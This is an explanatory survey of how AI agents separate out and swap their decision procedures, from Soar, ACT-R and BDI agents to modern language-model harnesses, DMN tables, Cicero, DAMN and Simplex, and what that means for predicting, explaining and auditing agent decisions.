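# Replaceable decision procedures in AI agents, and what they do to accountability

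## What it means for an agent's decision procedure to be replaceable

An AI agent is a software system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. A coding agent reads a set of program files, edits one and runs the tests; a customer-service agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund. An agent's decision procedure is the method that turns what the agent knows into one chosen action in each cycle. In some agents, a language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, picks each action as part of its ordinary output. In others, a separate piece of software makes the choice, such as a table of rules, a formula or a search program. An engineer can replace that piece without changing the rest of the agent.

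Builders of earlier AI agents mostly wrote the procedure for choosing the next action by hand. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes how current systems often use a general-purpose model instead, which makes them far more flexible but also adds uncertainty to each step. A replaceable decision procedure is partly a return to the older practice, though a language model still does much of the agent's other work.

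### The agent loop and the harness

Nearly all language-model agents run some version of the same cycle, called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a request, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

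In this loop, the model's reply is the choice of action. Other software may restrict where a command can run, or hold it until the user approves, but nothing else compares one action with another. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides the loop into smaller steps: the agent collects an observation, retrieves relevant memories, proposes an action, validates it and executes it. Because these steps are separate, an engineer could have the model propose actions and something else choose among them.

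The harness is the software around the model, which prepares the model's input, carries out its actions and determines when to retry or stop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it similarly, but also includes where the agent stores its state and when it runs checks. (In an older sense, a harness is a rig that runs a finished agent against test tasks and grades it.) Under the test proposed in *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), a harness must run a loop during the task, give the model tools to perceive and alter its environment, manage what enters the model's context, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. The last requirement means that even an agent whose model picks every action has some choices written into ordinary code. Codex, for example, automatically condenses a conversation once it passes a set length.

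### Two places to put the choice

Under model-driven control, also called monolithic control, the language model picks each action. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) says a fully autonomous agent "decides everything": which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop. Anthropic's earlier *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguished such agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in code and models work inside the steps. It recommended agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warned of higher costs and compounding errors.

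*LLM-as-Code* (2026) turns that warning into a general objection. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so letting it choose the next step means sampling the program's control flow. If each choice can be wrong, the chance of a flawless run shrinks as the run gets longer. With 99 percent accuracy per step and independent errors, a hundred-step run is flawless about 37 percent of the time. The arithmetic is right, but most tasks don't need a flawless run. An agent in a loop gets the result of each action back and can often repair a bad one. The objection is strongest when an action is hard to undo, and paying out money is harder to undo than editing a file.

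At the other extreme, the choice is made by a decision module, a separate piece of software that holds the decision procedure and can be replaced without rebuilding the rest of the agent. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) describes a general version of this design. The module receives a decision context, which is everything the agent gives it at the moment of choice: the options, the history so far, any budgets or limits, and signals. A signal is a single estimated quantity, such as a probability of fraud. The language model may summarise the history, estimate the signals and draw up the options, but the module chooses among them. In Sun's version it chooses deterministically, so the same context always yields the same action. The context itself may still be noisy, because a model can produce different estimates from the same evidence.

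This narrow connection makes the module replaceable, because any procedure that accepts the same context and returns one of the same options will fit. People can also change a model-driven agent by rewriting its instructions or installing a different model. But that may change how the agent reads the evidence, makes estimates and words its reply, as well as what it chooses, so it is hard to tell which change produced a new outcome.

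*Bellman Language Models* (2026) goes further in this direction than most. Its controller for telephone support chooses each message from the current state of the conversation, and calls a language model only when the state doesn't determine what to send, such as when a customer goes off script. In one worked conversation, the state always determined the message, so the model was never called. The system can also run without a language model. The controller then handles those cases by asking a fixed question about what the customer sees on the phone.

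Being able to swap a module doesn't mean the swap will help. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) kept one agent loop fixed and tried different controllers in it, including a set of rules and a small language model. It found that decision-model controllers raised the agent's cost without improving its success. The agent consulted these controllers only when certain events occurred, and the main model chose the other actions. With the small language model as controller, an attempt averaged 3.65 consultations over 17.8 steps.

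### Where deployed agents sit

Mixed arrangements of this sort are the norm. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in production or pilot use and found that 16 followed predefined workflows. One of these agents, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order; the model can make choices only within each step. Only one agent explored without such constraints, and it ran in a sandbox. In the accompanying survey, 68 percent of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The respondents came largely through the researchers' own networks, and the data end in November 2025, so the exact shares may well have changed since. The teams said they give up some capability for more control because reliability is their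 main problem, and that reason seems less likely to have changed.

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced 917 model outputs in the source code of 40 popular open-source agents to the places that use them. About 48 percent of the outputs could reach a decision, meaning that the output could select which operations run next or could itself run as code. Of the 40 agents, 36 had at least one such output. Among agents built for software engineering, the share ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so an agent's purpose is a poor guide to how many of its model's outputs can reach a decision. These figures count paths through the code, not how often a model's output changed what an agent did.

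STORM, a research agent, shows how awkward it can be to say where a decision procedure is. It asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and instructs it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". The surrounding program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. The decision procedure includes both the model and the string comparison, and someone who read only one of them would misunderstand how STORM decides.

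Commercial products also occupy the middle. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, documentation from Amazon's cloud division, describes rules kept outside the agent's code that permit or forbid each tool call passing through a gateway. A rule can depend on what happened earlier in the session or on a score from another service. One AWS example lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds of less than 500 dollars. Such a rule is explicit and easy to replace, but it only limits what the agent may do. It would allow a 200-dollar refund without determining whether the agent should pay it.

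### One claim, three procedures

To decide on that 200-dollar claim, a refund agent has read the customer's message and the order history, and a model has estimated a probability of 0.15 that the claim is fraudulent. The agent can pay, refuse, or pass the case to a person. In this example, with illustrative figures, paying a fraudulent claim costs the firm 200 dollars, and refusing an honest one costs 120, say in lost custom and complaint handling. Passing the case to a person costs 40 in staff time, whether or not the claim is honest. Paying an honest claim counts as no loss because the firm owes the money, and refusing a fraudulent one also counts as no loss.

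| Action | Cost if honest | Cost if fraudulent | Expected cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 200 | 30 | 200 |
| Refuse | 120 | 0 | 102 | 120 |
| Pass to a person | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An agent estimates a 0.15 probability that a claim is fraudulent. If its decision module minimises expected cost, it pays the claim, because paying has an expected loss of 30 (a 0.15 chance of losing 200) and refusing has an expected loss of 102 (a 0.85 chance of losing 120). A module that minimises the worst-case loss passes the claim to a person, because that action has the smallest maximum loss. A module with the rule "refuse whenever the fraud probability exceeds 0.10" refuses it. The facts and the estimate are the same in all three cases, so the module alone determines whether the customer gets the money, waits, or gets nothing.

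All of these are explicit decision rules, meaning decision procedures written as code, a table or a formula outside the language model. They are all working correctly, but they use different parts of the decision context. The worst-case rule ignores the probability, so it would pass the claim on at 0.01 as readily as at 0.15, while the threshold rule ignores the costs. A refusal here wastes 72 dollars by the expected-cost calculation, but a firm that had just lost money to a fraud ring might want the rule that refuses for a while. Choosing among these rules is a policy decision that may take only a few lines of code to implement.

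A model-driven agent instructed to treat customers fairly and watch for fraud might pay the same claim. It might do so because it weighed the costs much as the expected-cost rule does, or because the message was polite. We can't determine which from the payment alone.

### Predicting a decision, explaining it and answering for it

Suppose instead that the agent used the threshold rule and the refused customer complains. Anyone who had the rule and the estimate could have predicted the agent's decision on the claim without running the agent. A language model with its randomness switched off might also give the same output for identical input, but people would still have to run it to find out what that output is.

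Explaining the decision means saying afterwards which facts and which procedure produced it. "The estimate was 0.15 and the rule refuses above 0.10" fully explains the choice, though it leaves open where the 0.15 came from. Answering for the decision means that some person or firm has to justify using that rule on that customer, and put things right if the rule was a bad one. An explanation can be complete without identifying anyone responsible. An engineer who has since left may have set the number at 0.10, or it may have been a supplier's default that no one looked at. A model-driven agent can be hard to predict and still have an obvious owner, if one firm trained the model, wrote the harness and runs the service.

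Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate some terms that are easy to run together here. Accountability is the goal: the ability to determine whether a system complied with its rules and who must answer if it did not. Auditability is the property of leaving enough trustworthy evidence for that to be possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from the evidence. They imagine an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf; the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Whether anyone can then establish what happened, whether it broke a policy and who was responsible depends on what the system stored at the time. (They break auditability into five conditions, one of them being protection of the evidence against silent changes.)

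Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This nearly follows from their definitions, but a weaker form of accountability is still possible without auditability. For example, a firm could accept liability by reimbursing every customer who complains, yet keep no records, so nobody would know whether its agent had broken a rule.

If an agent's refund rule is in its own module, people can replace it without replacing the model. An auditor can read the rule, run last year's claims through it, and count how many outcomes a different rule would have changed. This is much harder to do cleanly when the choice is made somewhere inside a model's reply. But because the rule can be replaced, the current one may not be the one that refused a claim in March, so it also becomes easier to lose track of which rule made a decision.

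## How the choice step is separated out, and what can fill it

Decades before language models, researchers gave their agents a separate choice step, because the agents ran on if-then rules and several rules often applied at once.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a four-rule thermostat example from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. One rule turns on the furnace when the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Another calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater when the temperature is below 32. At 20 degrees with the furnace off, both rules apply and neither refers to the other, so something outside the rules has to determine which goes first. This is usually called conflict resolution, and the simplest method is to take whichever rule comes first in the file.

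### Soar

Soar, an architecture for general AI agents that dates from the early 1980s, uses a more elaborate method in which some rules propose possible actions, called operators, and others compare them by attaching preferences. A preference can mark an operator as acceptable, rejected, best, or better or worse than another. All matching rules fire in parallel. When no more can fire, a decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator, and further rules carry it out. One rejection removes an operator however many preferences support it, so the description of preferences as votes in a Penn State help page, *What PREFERENCES are*, is only roughly right.

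Soar separates the choice from everything else, but according to its manual, the decision procedure is fixed. A programmer changes what the agent chooses by rewriting the preferences that the procedure interprets. In a Soar version of the refund agent, preference rules would set the refund policy. One rule might reject paying when the account has a fraud flag, and another might rank passing the case to a person above refusing it.

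Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, lists three ways this part of Soar's cycle can fail: no rule proposes an operator, several operators remain and the preferences don't distinguish them, or the agent selects an operator but lacks the knowledge to apply it. Each failure produces an impasse. Soar records the type of impasse and opens a substate, a smaller problem with its own operators and decisions, and works there until the impasse ends.

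The Soar tutorial demonstrates this with a puzzle about measuring out water by filling, emptying and pouring between jugs. (*NL2GenSym* (2025) uses the same puzzle, and its best solution takes five decision cycles.) The tutorial's rules normally mark the operators as indifferent, meaning any of them will do. Without that mark, the agent stops at its first decision with a tie. Once a substate resolves the tie, Soar can turn the reasoning into a new rule that keeps the same tie from stopping the agent again.

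*CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation agent that sends the details of an impasse to a language model for advice, then turns the reply into a permanent rule. This gives an auditor a readable rule, which is more than a model's reply usually offers. But the agent's policy grows without anyone editing it, and each new rule may come from a single model reply. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with several dozen modern systems and finds that none of the modern ones combines all of Soar's mechanism: a typed impasse, an isolated sub-problem and a stored rule at the end. CogRec has all three because it runs on Soar.

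### ACT-R

ACT-R is a model of human thinking that psychologists use to simulate people doing tasks. It also runs on if-then rules, but it settles conflicts with numbers. Whenever the part of the system that fires rules is free, it collects every rule whose conditions match the current situation, and the rule with the highest utility fires. Belavkin and Ritter (2004), in *OPTIMIST*, give the formula that ACT-R used at the time:

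Uᵢ = PᵢG − Cᵢ + ξ

Here Pᵢ is the share of past attempts in which rule i led to success, Cᵢ is its average cost, usually in time, and G is the value of the goal in the same units as the cost. The last term, ξ, is random noise with a mean of zero. Suppose G is 20 seconds, one rule takes 3 seconds and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and another takes 6 seconds and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Without noise, their utilities are 13 and 12, so the first rule would always fire. If the noise on each has a standard deviation of 1, the first rule fires about 76 percent of the time.

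The noise is there because people are inconsistent, and it also gives another chance to a rule that did badly early on. Neither reason applies well to refunds, where the noise would mean treating identical claims differently.

Newer versions of ACT-R learn a rule's utility directly from rewards. Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, write the update as

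Uᵢ(n) = Uᵢ(n − 1) + α[Rᵢ(n) − Uᵢ(n − 1)]

where α is a learning rate and Rᵢ(n) is the reward minus the time between choosing the rule and receiving the reward. If a rule's utility is 10, the time-adjusted reward is 15 and α is 0.2, the new utility is 11. The noise remains. So what enters an ACT-R choice is a set of matching rules with their utilities, and what leaves is one rule. By default, each firing takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time, as Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, explain.

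Unlike Soar's users, ACT-R researchers have repeatedly replaced the procedure itself. Belavkin and Ritter did so because ACT-R models kept making mistakes late in training, after real subjects had mostly stopped. The noise level was the same for every rule and never fell. For each rule, their replacement, OPTIMIST, divides the total effort spent by the number of successes and draws a random value around the result. It then fires the rule with the lowest value. The noise for a rule shrinks as that rule succeeds more often. In one simulation of mice learning which door to use, the fit to the animals' error curve (R²) rose from 0.85 to 0.93. This is evidence that OPTIMIST models mice better, not that it makes better decisions. The swap was fairly easy because OPTIMIST needs only the success counts and effort totals that ACT-R already kept.

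Gall and Frühwirth note that in the standard ACT-R software, changing the choice procedure could require detailed knowledge of the program's internals. They rewrote ACT-R so that matching rules first go into a list, called the conflict set, and a separate step reduces the list to one rule. They implemented four strategies for that step: the two utility formulas above, a version of OPTIMIST, and a filter that stops the same rule from firing twice on the same facts and can be combined with any of the others.

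### Belief-desire-intention agents

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores beliefs about the world, goals it could pursue, and intentions, which are goals it has committed to along with partly finished plans for reaching them. As Fan and Lan describe it, an intention persists until some condition makes the agent reconsider it. The agent therefore doesn't have to replan after every new observation.

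Jason is a platform for programming such agents. It starts each cycle by picking one waiting event. Omicini's *AgentSpeak(L) & Jason* divides events into external ones, such as an arriving message, and internal ones, such as a changed belief or a new goal. Jason then finds the plans that suit both the event and the agent's current beliefs, picks one, and adds it to the agent's intentions. Finally, it picks one intention and carries out its next step. A separate selection function makes each of these three choices. The default functions are crude. For instance, the one for plans takes the first suitable plan in the file.

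The Jason manual describes these functions as "fully customisable", meaning that a programmer can replace any of them with Java code. Programmers can also attach labels to plans for a selection function to use. A refund agent might have one plan that pays claims under 500 dollars and another that passes any claim to a person, and both would apply to a 200-dollar claim. The default function picks whichever plan comes first in the file. A replacement could read an expected cost from each plan's label and pick the cheaper plan.

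Having three slots complicates an audit. Someone who reads only the plan-selection function might conclude that the agent pays a claim. But if the intention-selection function keeps choosing other customers' cases, the claim is never paid, which looks the same to the customer as a refusal.

### Language agents and Sun's notation

Sumers and colleagues adapted these ideas to language models in a framework called CoALA. In each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. The input is the agent's working memory, which holds recent observations, active goals and anything retrieved from longer-term storage. A language model usually proposes the actions. Hand-written rules, a learned function or a language model can then assign each action a value. The selection step can take the highest-valued action, hold a majority vote, or use softmax, a formula that gives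 higher-valued actions a greater chance of being picked. It may also reject every candidate and send the agent back to propose more. Executing an action may produce a new observation, and the cycle then repeats.

Of the five well-known agents from 2022 and 2023 that Sumers and colleagues sorted into this scheme, only Tree of Thoughts had separate steps for proposing, evaluating and selecting. ReAct, the template for many later agents, reasons about the situation and then proposes a single action. A better selector would not help ReAct, because it would have only one candidate to accept or reject. SayCan, a kitchen robot, instead scores every skill on a fixed list of 551 by combining a language model's estimate with a learned value.

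A selector can choose only from the list of candidates it is given. If the model never proposes asking the customer for a photo of the broken item, no selector can choose that option, and an auditor who examines only the selector will find nothing wrong.

Sun gives the most compact description of the slot. A decision point is a triple (A, c, δ). A is a finite set of candidate actions, c is the decision context, and δ is the decision function, which takes c and returns one action from A. Often some actions aren't allowed in a given context, because of a budget or a time limit, for example. Sun writes F(c) for the ones that are, and a common choice of δ is then

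δ(c) = the action a in F(c) with the highest U(a, c)

U(a, c) = R(a, c) − Σₖ λₖCₖ(a, c)

where R is the reward from taking action a in context c, each Cₖ is a cost, and each λₖ is a weight that fixes how much that cost matters. Sun uses the same notation for choosing which language model should answer a query and for deciding how much computation to spend on it.

The older designs mostly fit. In Soar, A is the set of proposed operators and c includes their preferences. ACT-R fits less well because its noise violates Sun's requirement that δ be deterministic. Counting the random number as part of c could fix this, and it would also be sensible to store that number.

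### What can go in the slot

The simplest δ is a threshold, such as the rule that refuses above 0.10. An auditor can read off the number and apply it to any past claim. Thresholds can also replace a calculation of expected costs. In the refund example, paying costs 200p on average, where p is the probability of fraud, and passing the case to a person costs 40. Paying is therefore cheapest when p is below 0.20. Refusing costs 120(1 − p) on average, which falls below 40 once p exceeds about 0.67. The firm could therefore delete its cost figures and use two thresholds, paying below 0.20, refusing above 0.67, and passing everything else to a person.

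A fixed threshold of 0.20 would give the same decisions as minimising expected cost until the size of the claims changed. For a 1,000-dollar claim with the other costs unchanged, paying is cheapest only when p is below 0.04. The old threshold would still approve a claim with p at 0.19, accepting an expected loss of 190 dollars to save 40 dollars of staff time. An auditor who saw only "0.20" could not tell that it had depended on the size of the claim.

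A constrained utility maximiser, which is Sun's formula above, makes the costs explicit, so an auditor can read the weights and constraints and calculate how close the decision was. But the weights can interact in ways their authors don't expect. Suppose again that p = 0.15, and that the day's refund budget has run out, so paying is not in F(c). Passing the case on costs 40 and refusing costs 102, so the agent passes it on. Now a manager who is worried about slow service adds a cost of 3 dollars for each hour a customer waits, and a review takes 24 hours. Passing the case on now costs 112, so the agent refuses the claim instead. The manager wanted to help customers, but the agent now turns away people who are probably honest. An auditor can calculate with one line of algebra that the switch happens at about 2.58 dollars an hour. It is harder to notice a cost that nobody wrote down, such as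 the time a refused customer spends appealing.

A program can compare every action if there are only three, but it needs a solver if there are millions of combinations, as in scheduling. Some solvers also produce a proof that other software can check.

Decision tables are more common in business. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from an industry consortium called the Object Management Group, defines a format for them that managers as well as programmers can read. Each row has conditions on the inputs and a result. The refund policy might look like this:

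| U | Fraud probability | Amount in dollars | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.20 | below 500 | Pay |
| 2 | below 0.20 | 500 or more | Pass to a person |
| 3 | 0.20 to 0.67 | any | Pass to a person |
| 4 | above 0.67 | any | Refuse |

The letter in the corner is the hit policy, which determines what happens when a case matches more than one row, so an auditor needs to know it as well as the rows. Suppose someone adds a fifth row that pays anyone who has been a customer for ten years. Such a customer with a fraud probability of 0.8 now matches both row 4 and row 5. Under U, for unique, this is an error because no two rows may match the same case. Under F, for first, row 4 applies and the agent refuses. Under P, for priority, the answer depends on a separate ranking of the possible results. Under C, for collect, the table returns both results.

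A table is probably the easiest of these procedures to audit. Each decision can be traced to a numbered row, and software can search the whole table for gaps and overlaps before anyone uses it. Cases that the table's author didn't foresee are harder to handle. If the fraud estimate is missing, no row in the table above matches, and the result is null unless the author has set a default. Tables also grow quickly, since five inputs with three ranges each make 243 combinations.

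The procedures described so far handle one decision at a time. A search simulates what each action would lead to, what the agent could do next, and so on, and then picks the first action of the best sequence. For the 200-dollar claim, suppose the agent can also ask for a photo of the damage, at a cost of 5 dollars. Honest customers send one 90 percent of the time and fraudulent ones 30 percent. If a photo arrives, the fraud probability falls from 0.15 to about 0.06 and the agent should pay. If none arrives, it rises to about 0.55 and the agent should pass the case on. The expected cost of asking is 21.60 dollars including the 5, against 30 for paying at once, but a rule that compared only the immediate costs of paying, refusing and passing on would miss this saving.

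The auditor can read the sequence of actions that the search ranked highest, the alternatives it examined and the value it assigned to each. But those values are only as good as the simulation. If fraudsters can fake a photo as easily as honest customers can take one, asking for a photo costs 5 dollars and doesn't help detect fraud. With ten possible actions at each step, looking six steps ahead means a million sequences, so real systems examine only a fraction of them, and a faster computer may produce a different decision because it can examine more. In some language agents, including Tree of Thoughts, a language model both proposes the steps and estimates their value. The auditor can then read the search algorithm, but most of the judgement still happens inside the model.

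Finally, the slot can hold a language model that receives the context and a list of options and returns one of them. This differs from model-driven control because the call only makes the choice, so another model or a table could replace it. An auditor can rerun old cases and read the prompt and any reasons the model gave, but can't assume those reasons produced the choice. The model might return something that isn't on the list, or choose differently when the options are in another order.

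In exchange, the model has some ability to handle cases that nobody planned for. A customer may write that the broken item was a present for a relative who has since died, and the DMN table has no column for that. Sumers and colleagues generalize this trade-off, describing code as readable but brittle and models as opaque but better at coping with new situations. They recommend using code sparingly, for generic algorithms such as tree search. That advice makes sense for an agent with many different tasks, but it seems less persuasive for refunds, where most cases look alike and a refused customer may want to know the rule.

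### Cicero

Meta's Cicero, which its developers described in *Science* in 2022, is a historical example of a system that used a planner to decide what to do and a language model to talk to the other players. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players need allies to do well, so they have to persuade others to cooperate.

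On each turn, a model trained on human games predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far. A planning engine then adjusted those predictions over many rounds, shifting each player towards moves that would do well against the others' predicted moves, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. This produced a planned move for Cicero and a likely or desirable move for the player it was about to write to. The developers called these planned moves an intent. The dialogue model used the intent, the board and the earlier messages to write a matching message. Filters then threw out messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would have hurt Cicero's position.

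In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than double the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. The score is for the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the separation contributed. The benefit for an audit is clearer, because anyone with the logs could check whether a message matched the intent behind it.

Even so, the two parts weren't independent. Messages from other players went back into the predictions, so the plan could change after Cicero had written to someone. A promise that matched the intent when Cicero sent it could be false by the end of the turn, without either part malfunctioning. The dialogue model had also learned from human games. A planner trained only by playing against itself might have chosen strong moves that no human would make, and the dialogue model would have had to justify them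 to allies with no similar examples in its training data. The agent could have become a worse negotiator even if the new planner produced intents in the correct format.

### What the interface has to fix

Two decision modules can accept the same fields and return the same type of answer without being interchangeable. For a swap to work, the agent's developers have to specify more than the input and output format.

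They need to fix the action set, including what each action does. If a new module returns "ask for a photo" and the rest of the agent has no code for that, the swap fails at once, which is at least easy to notice. It is harder to notice when an action changes but keeps its name. For example, "refuse" might once have sent the customer a form for appealing but now close the case. The module's 120-dollar cost for refusing an honest customer is then probably too low, even though nobody has changed the module.

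Signals need a fixed meaning and a fixed scale. A module built for numbers between 0 and 1 will treat a fraud estimate of 15 on a scale from 0 to 100 as near-certain fraud. Some procedures are more sensitive to scale than others. Suppose a softmax rule picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−0.1 × cost). With expected costs of 30, 40 and 102 dollars, it pays 73 percent of the time and passes the case on 27 percent of the time. If the same costs are entered in cents, it pays practically always. A rule that picks the lowest cost would behave the same in either unit, so a team using that rule could change the units without causing a problem until it later installed the softmax rule. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies softmax to the decisions of language models, cites a 2011 argument by Wilcox that the multiplier (0.1 here) can't be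 compared between contexts unless the utilities are on a common scale.

A new procedure may also need signals that the old one didn't use. Gall and Frühwirth tested their choice procedures on a model that plays rock, paper, scissors. For the reward-based procedure, they had to give a numerical reward to the rules that detect a win or a loss. For the success-and-cost procedure, they had to mark those rules with success or failure instead.

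The world can change between the observation and the action, so the interface should fix when the agent calls the module, how old the context may be, and how long the module may take. The Jason documentation describes an asynchronous mode, in which each agent starts its next cycle as soon as it finishes the last, and a synchronous mode, in which all agents go through their cycles in step. A slow selection function would delay its own agent in asynchronous mode and could delay every agent in synchronous mode. If a 30-second search replaces the refund agent's threshold, the customer may withdraw the claim before the search finishes. Gall and Frühwirth's version of ACT-R guards against such changes by requiring a rule's conditions to match when the system selects the rule and again when the rule fires 50 milliseconds later.

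Failure behaviour is probably the easiest of these to forget, since it doesn't appear while a module is working normally. When nothing can be chosen, Soar opens a substate, ACT-R waits for the situation to change, a CoALA agent goes back to proposing, and a DMN table returns null. Code written for one of these responses may behave unexpectedly when it gets another. For example, if the refund agent treats null as "no objection", it pays claims whose fraud estimate is missing.

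Ties need a rule as well. Gall and Frühwirth ran their rock, paper, scissors model with the noise off against an opponent who always played rock. All three moves started with equal utilities. With the reward-based procedure, which they checked against ACT-R 6.0, the model learned to play paper. With the success-and-cost procedure, which they checked against ACT-R 5.0, it kept playing rock and learned nothing, because a draw changed no utilities. The results differed because the two versions of ACT-R broke ties differently, following an undocumented rule that depended on the order of the source code. Draws changed no utilities under the reward-based procedure either, so that model would also have got stuck if it had opened with rock.

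## Switching or overriding the procedure while the agent runs

An engineer can replace an agent's decision module between runs, but some agents hold several decision procedures and switch between them while running. In Sun's notation, switching adds another decision point, whose options are decision functions instead of actions. Predicting such an agent's behavior requires knowing each of its procedures and the rule for choosing among them.

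### Routers

A router reads each request and sends it to one of several procedures. A firm might send ordinary refund claims to its decision table and send a language model the unusual ones, such as the claim about a present for a relative who has since died. The router chooses before any procedure has run, so it has to predict from the request alone which one will do better.

Suppose that 90 percent of claims are ordinary, and that the table handles 98 percent of those correctly but only 60 percent of the unusual ones, while the model handles 94 percent of ordinary claims and 85 percent of unusual ones correctly. The table alone then gets 94.2 percent of all claims right, the model alone gets 93.1 percent, and a perfect router gets 96.7 percent. A router that misdirects a fifth of each kind still gets 95.5 percent. If it misdirects more than about 41 percent of each kind, the firm would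 do better with the table alone. The gains are small because unusual claims are rare, and the firm has to maintain two procedures and a router to get them.

If the router and the table are both explicit rules, anyone with the code can still predict what happens to a claim that goes to the table. If the router is a language model, the outcomes of those claims become hard to predict too, because a slight change of wording might send a claim elsewhere. Two customers with the same fraud estimate and the same amount at stake could get different outcomes because one of them wrote a longer message.

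Some systems choose another procedure when one fails. Fan and Lan describe MIDCA, an older architecture in which one cycle works on the task and a second inspects a trace of that work, diagnoses failures and changes the reasoning method. They also describe GraSP, a recent system that selects from a library of skills, verifies the results and makes a limited number of repairs. If those aren't enough, it replans or falls back to ReAct, in which a language model picks each action. The least predictable procedure therefore handles the hardest cases, which is reasonable when the agent needs flexibility and mistakes do little harm. Control engineers usually do the opposite and fall back to a simpler procedure.

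### Voting in DAMN

*DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, in which several modules steer a robot together, whereas a router gives one procedure full control. Carnegie Mellon University used it on its Navlab self-driving vehicles in the 1990s. Each module, called a behaviour, handles one concern, such as avoiding obstacles, following the road or reaching a destination. Each behaviour votes on every possible steering command, from −1 to +1. An arbiter multiplies each vote by the behaviour's weight, adds up the results for each command and picks the command with the highest total.

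Voting on every command avoids a problem with averaging. If one behaviour steers left around a tree and another steers right, averaging their commands sends the agent straight into the tree. With voting, both behaviours can vote against going straight.

The weights still matter a great deal. In this made-up case, there is an obstacle ahead and the destination lies beyond it:

| Command | Obstacle avoidance vote | Goal seeking vote | Total with weights 0.75 and 0.25 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
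|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.325 | 0.15 |
| Straight | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The vehicle turns left with the first pair of weights and drives at the obstacle with equal weights. Its behavior changes when the weight on obstacle avoidance falls below about 0.52.

DAMN's users set the weights, and the arbiter rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose an engineer starts with weights of 0.75 for obstacle avoidance and 0.25 for goal seeking, then adds a road-following behaviour with a weight of 0.5 that votes the same way as goal seeking. After rescaling, obstacle avoidance's weight falls to 0.5 and the vehicle drives straight ahead, although nobody has edited the obstacle module or its original weight. DAMN lets engineers add behaviours without modifying the existing ones, but an addition can still change the effect the existing ones have.

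DAMN vehicles reached their goals and avoided obstacles with obstacle avoidance weighted at 0.75 and goal-seeking at 0.25, and also with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This is some evidence that the exact weights aren't critical, though both settings strongly favoured obstacle avoidance.

DAMN chooses its speed differently. Each speed behaviour gives the highest speed that meets its own constraint, and the arbiter takes the lowest of these. A single behaviour can therefore slow the vehicle regardless of the others, much as one rejection removes an operator in Soar. This method is better for a safety limit that should hold whatever the weights are.

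In *DAMN*, a separate mode manager can change the steering weights during a mission and switch a behaviour off by setting its weight to zero. Behaviours can also report the utility of possible future states instead of voting on commands. The arbiter then presumably has to predict which command leads to which state, so it makes more of the decision itself.

It can be hard to attribute a DAMN decision to any one module. In one worked example, one behaviour voted most strongly for a curvature of 0.040 and another for zero (straight ahead). The arbiter combined and smoothed their votes and commanded 0.033, which was neither behaviour's top choice. Explaining that turn requires the votes, the weights and the age of each vote. Age matters because the arbiter uses the latest vote from each behaviour, and a map planner might vote only once every ten seconds.

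### Simplex

The Simplex architecture lets a complex controller run only while a simpler one could still rescue the system. Its developers originally built it to make software replacement safe. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped the plant. A common protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. They point out that this creates an "upgrade paradox", because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, while upgrading the majority lets a bug bring down the system.

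Simplex instead replaces a module in four stages. It creates the new module, gives it live input while monitoring its output without using it, waits for that output to settle, and then turns the old module off and the new one on. In a demonstration, audience members could insert bugs into software that balanced an upright pendulum. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

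Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can run the fast one under a timer, prevent it from adding or altering items, and check that its output is in order. If it is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

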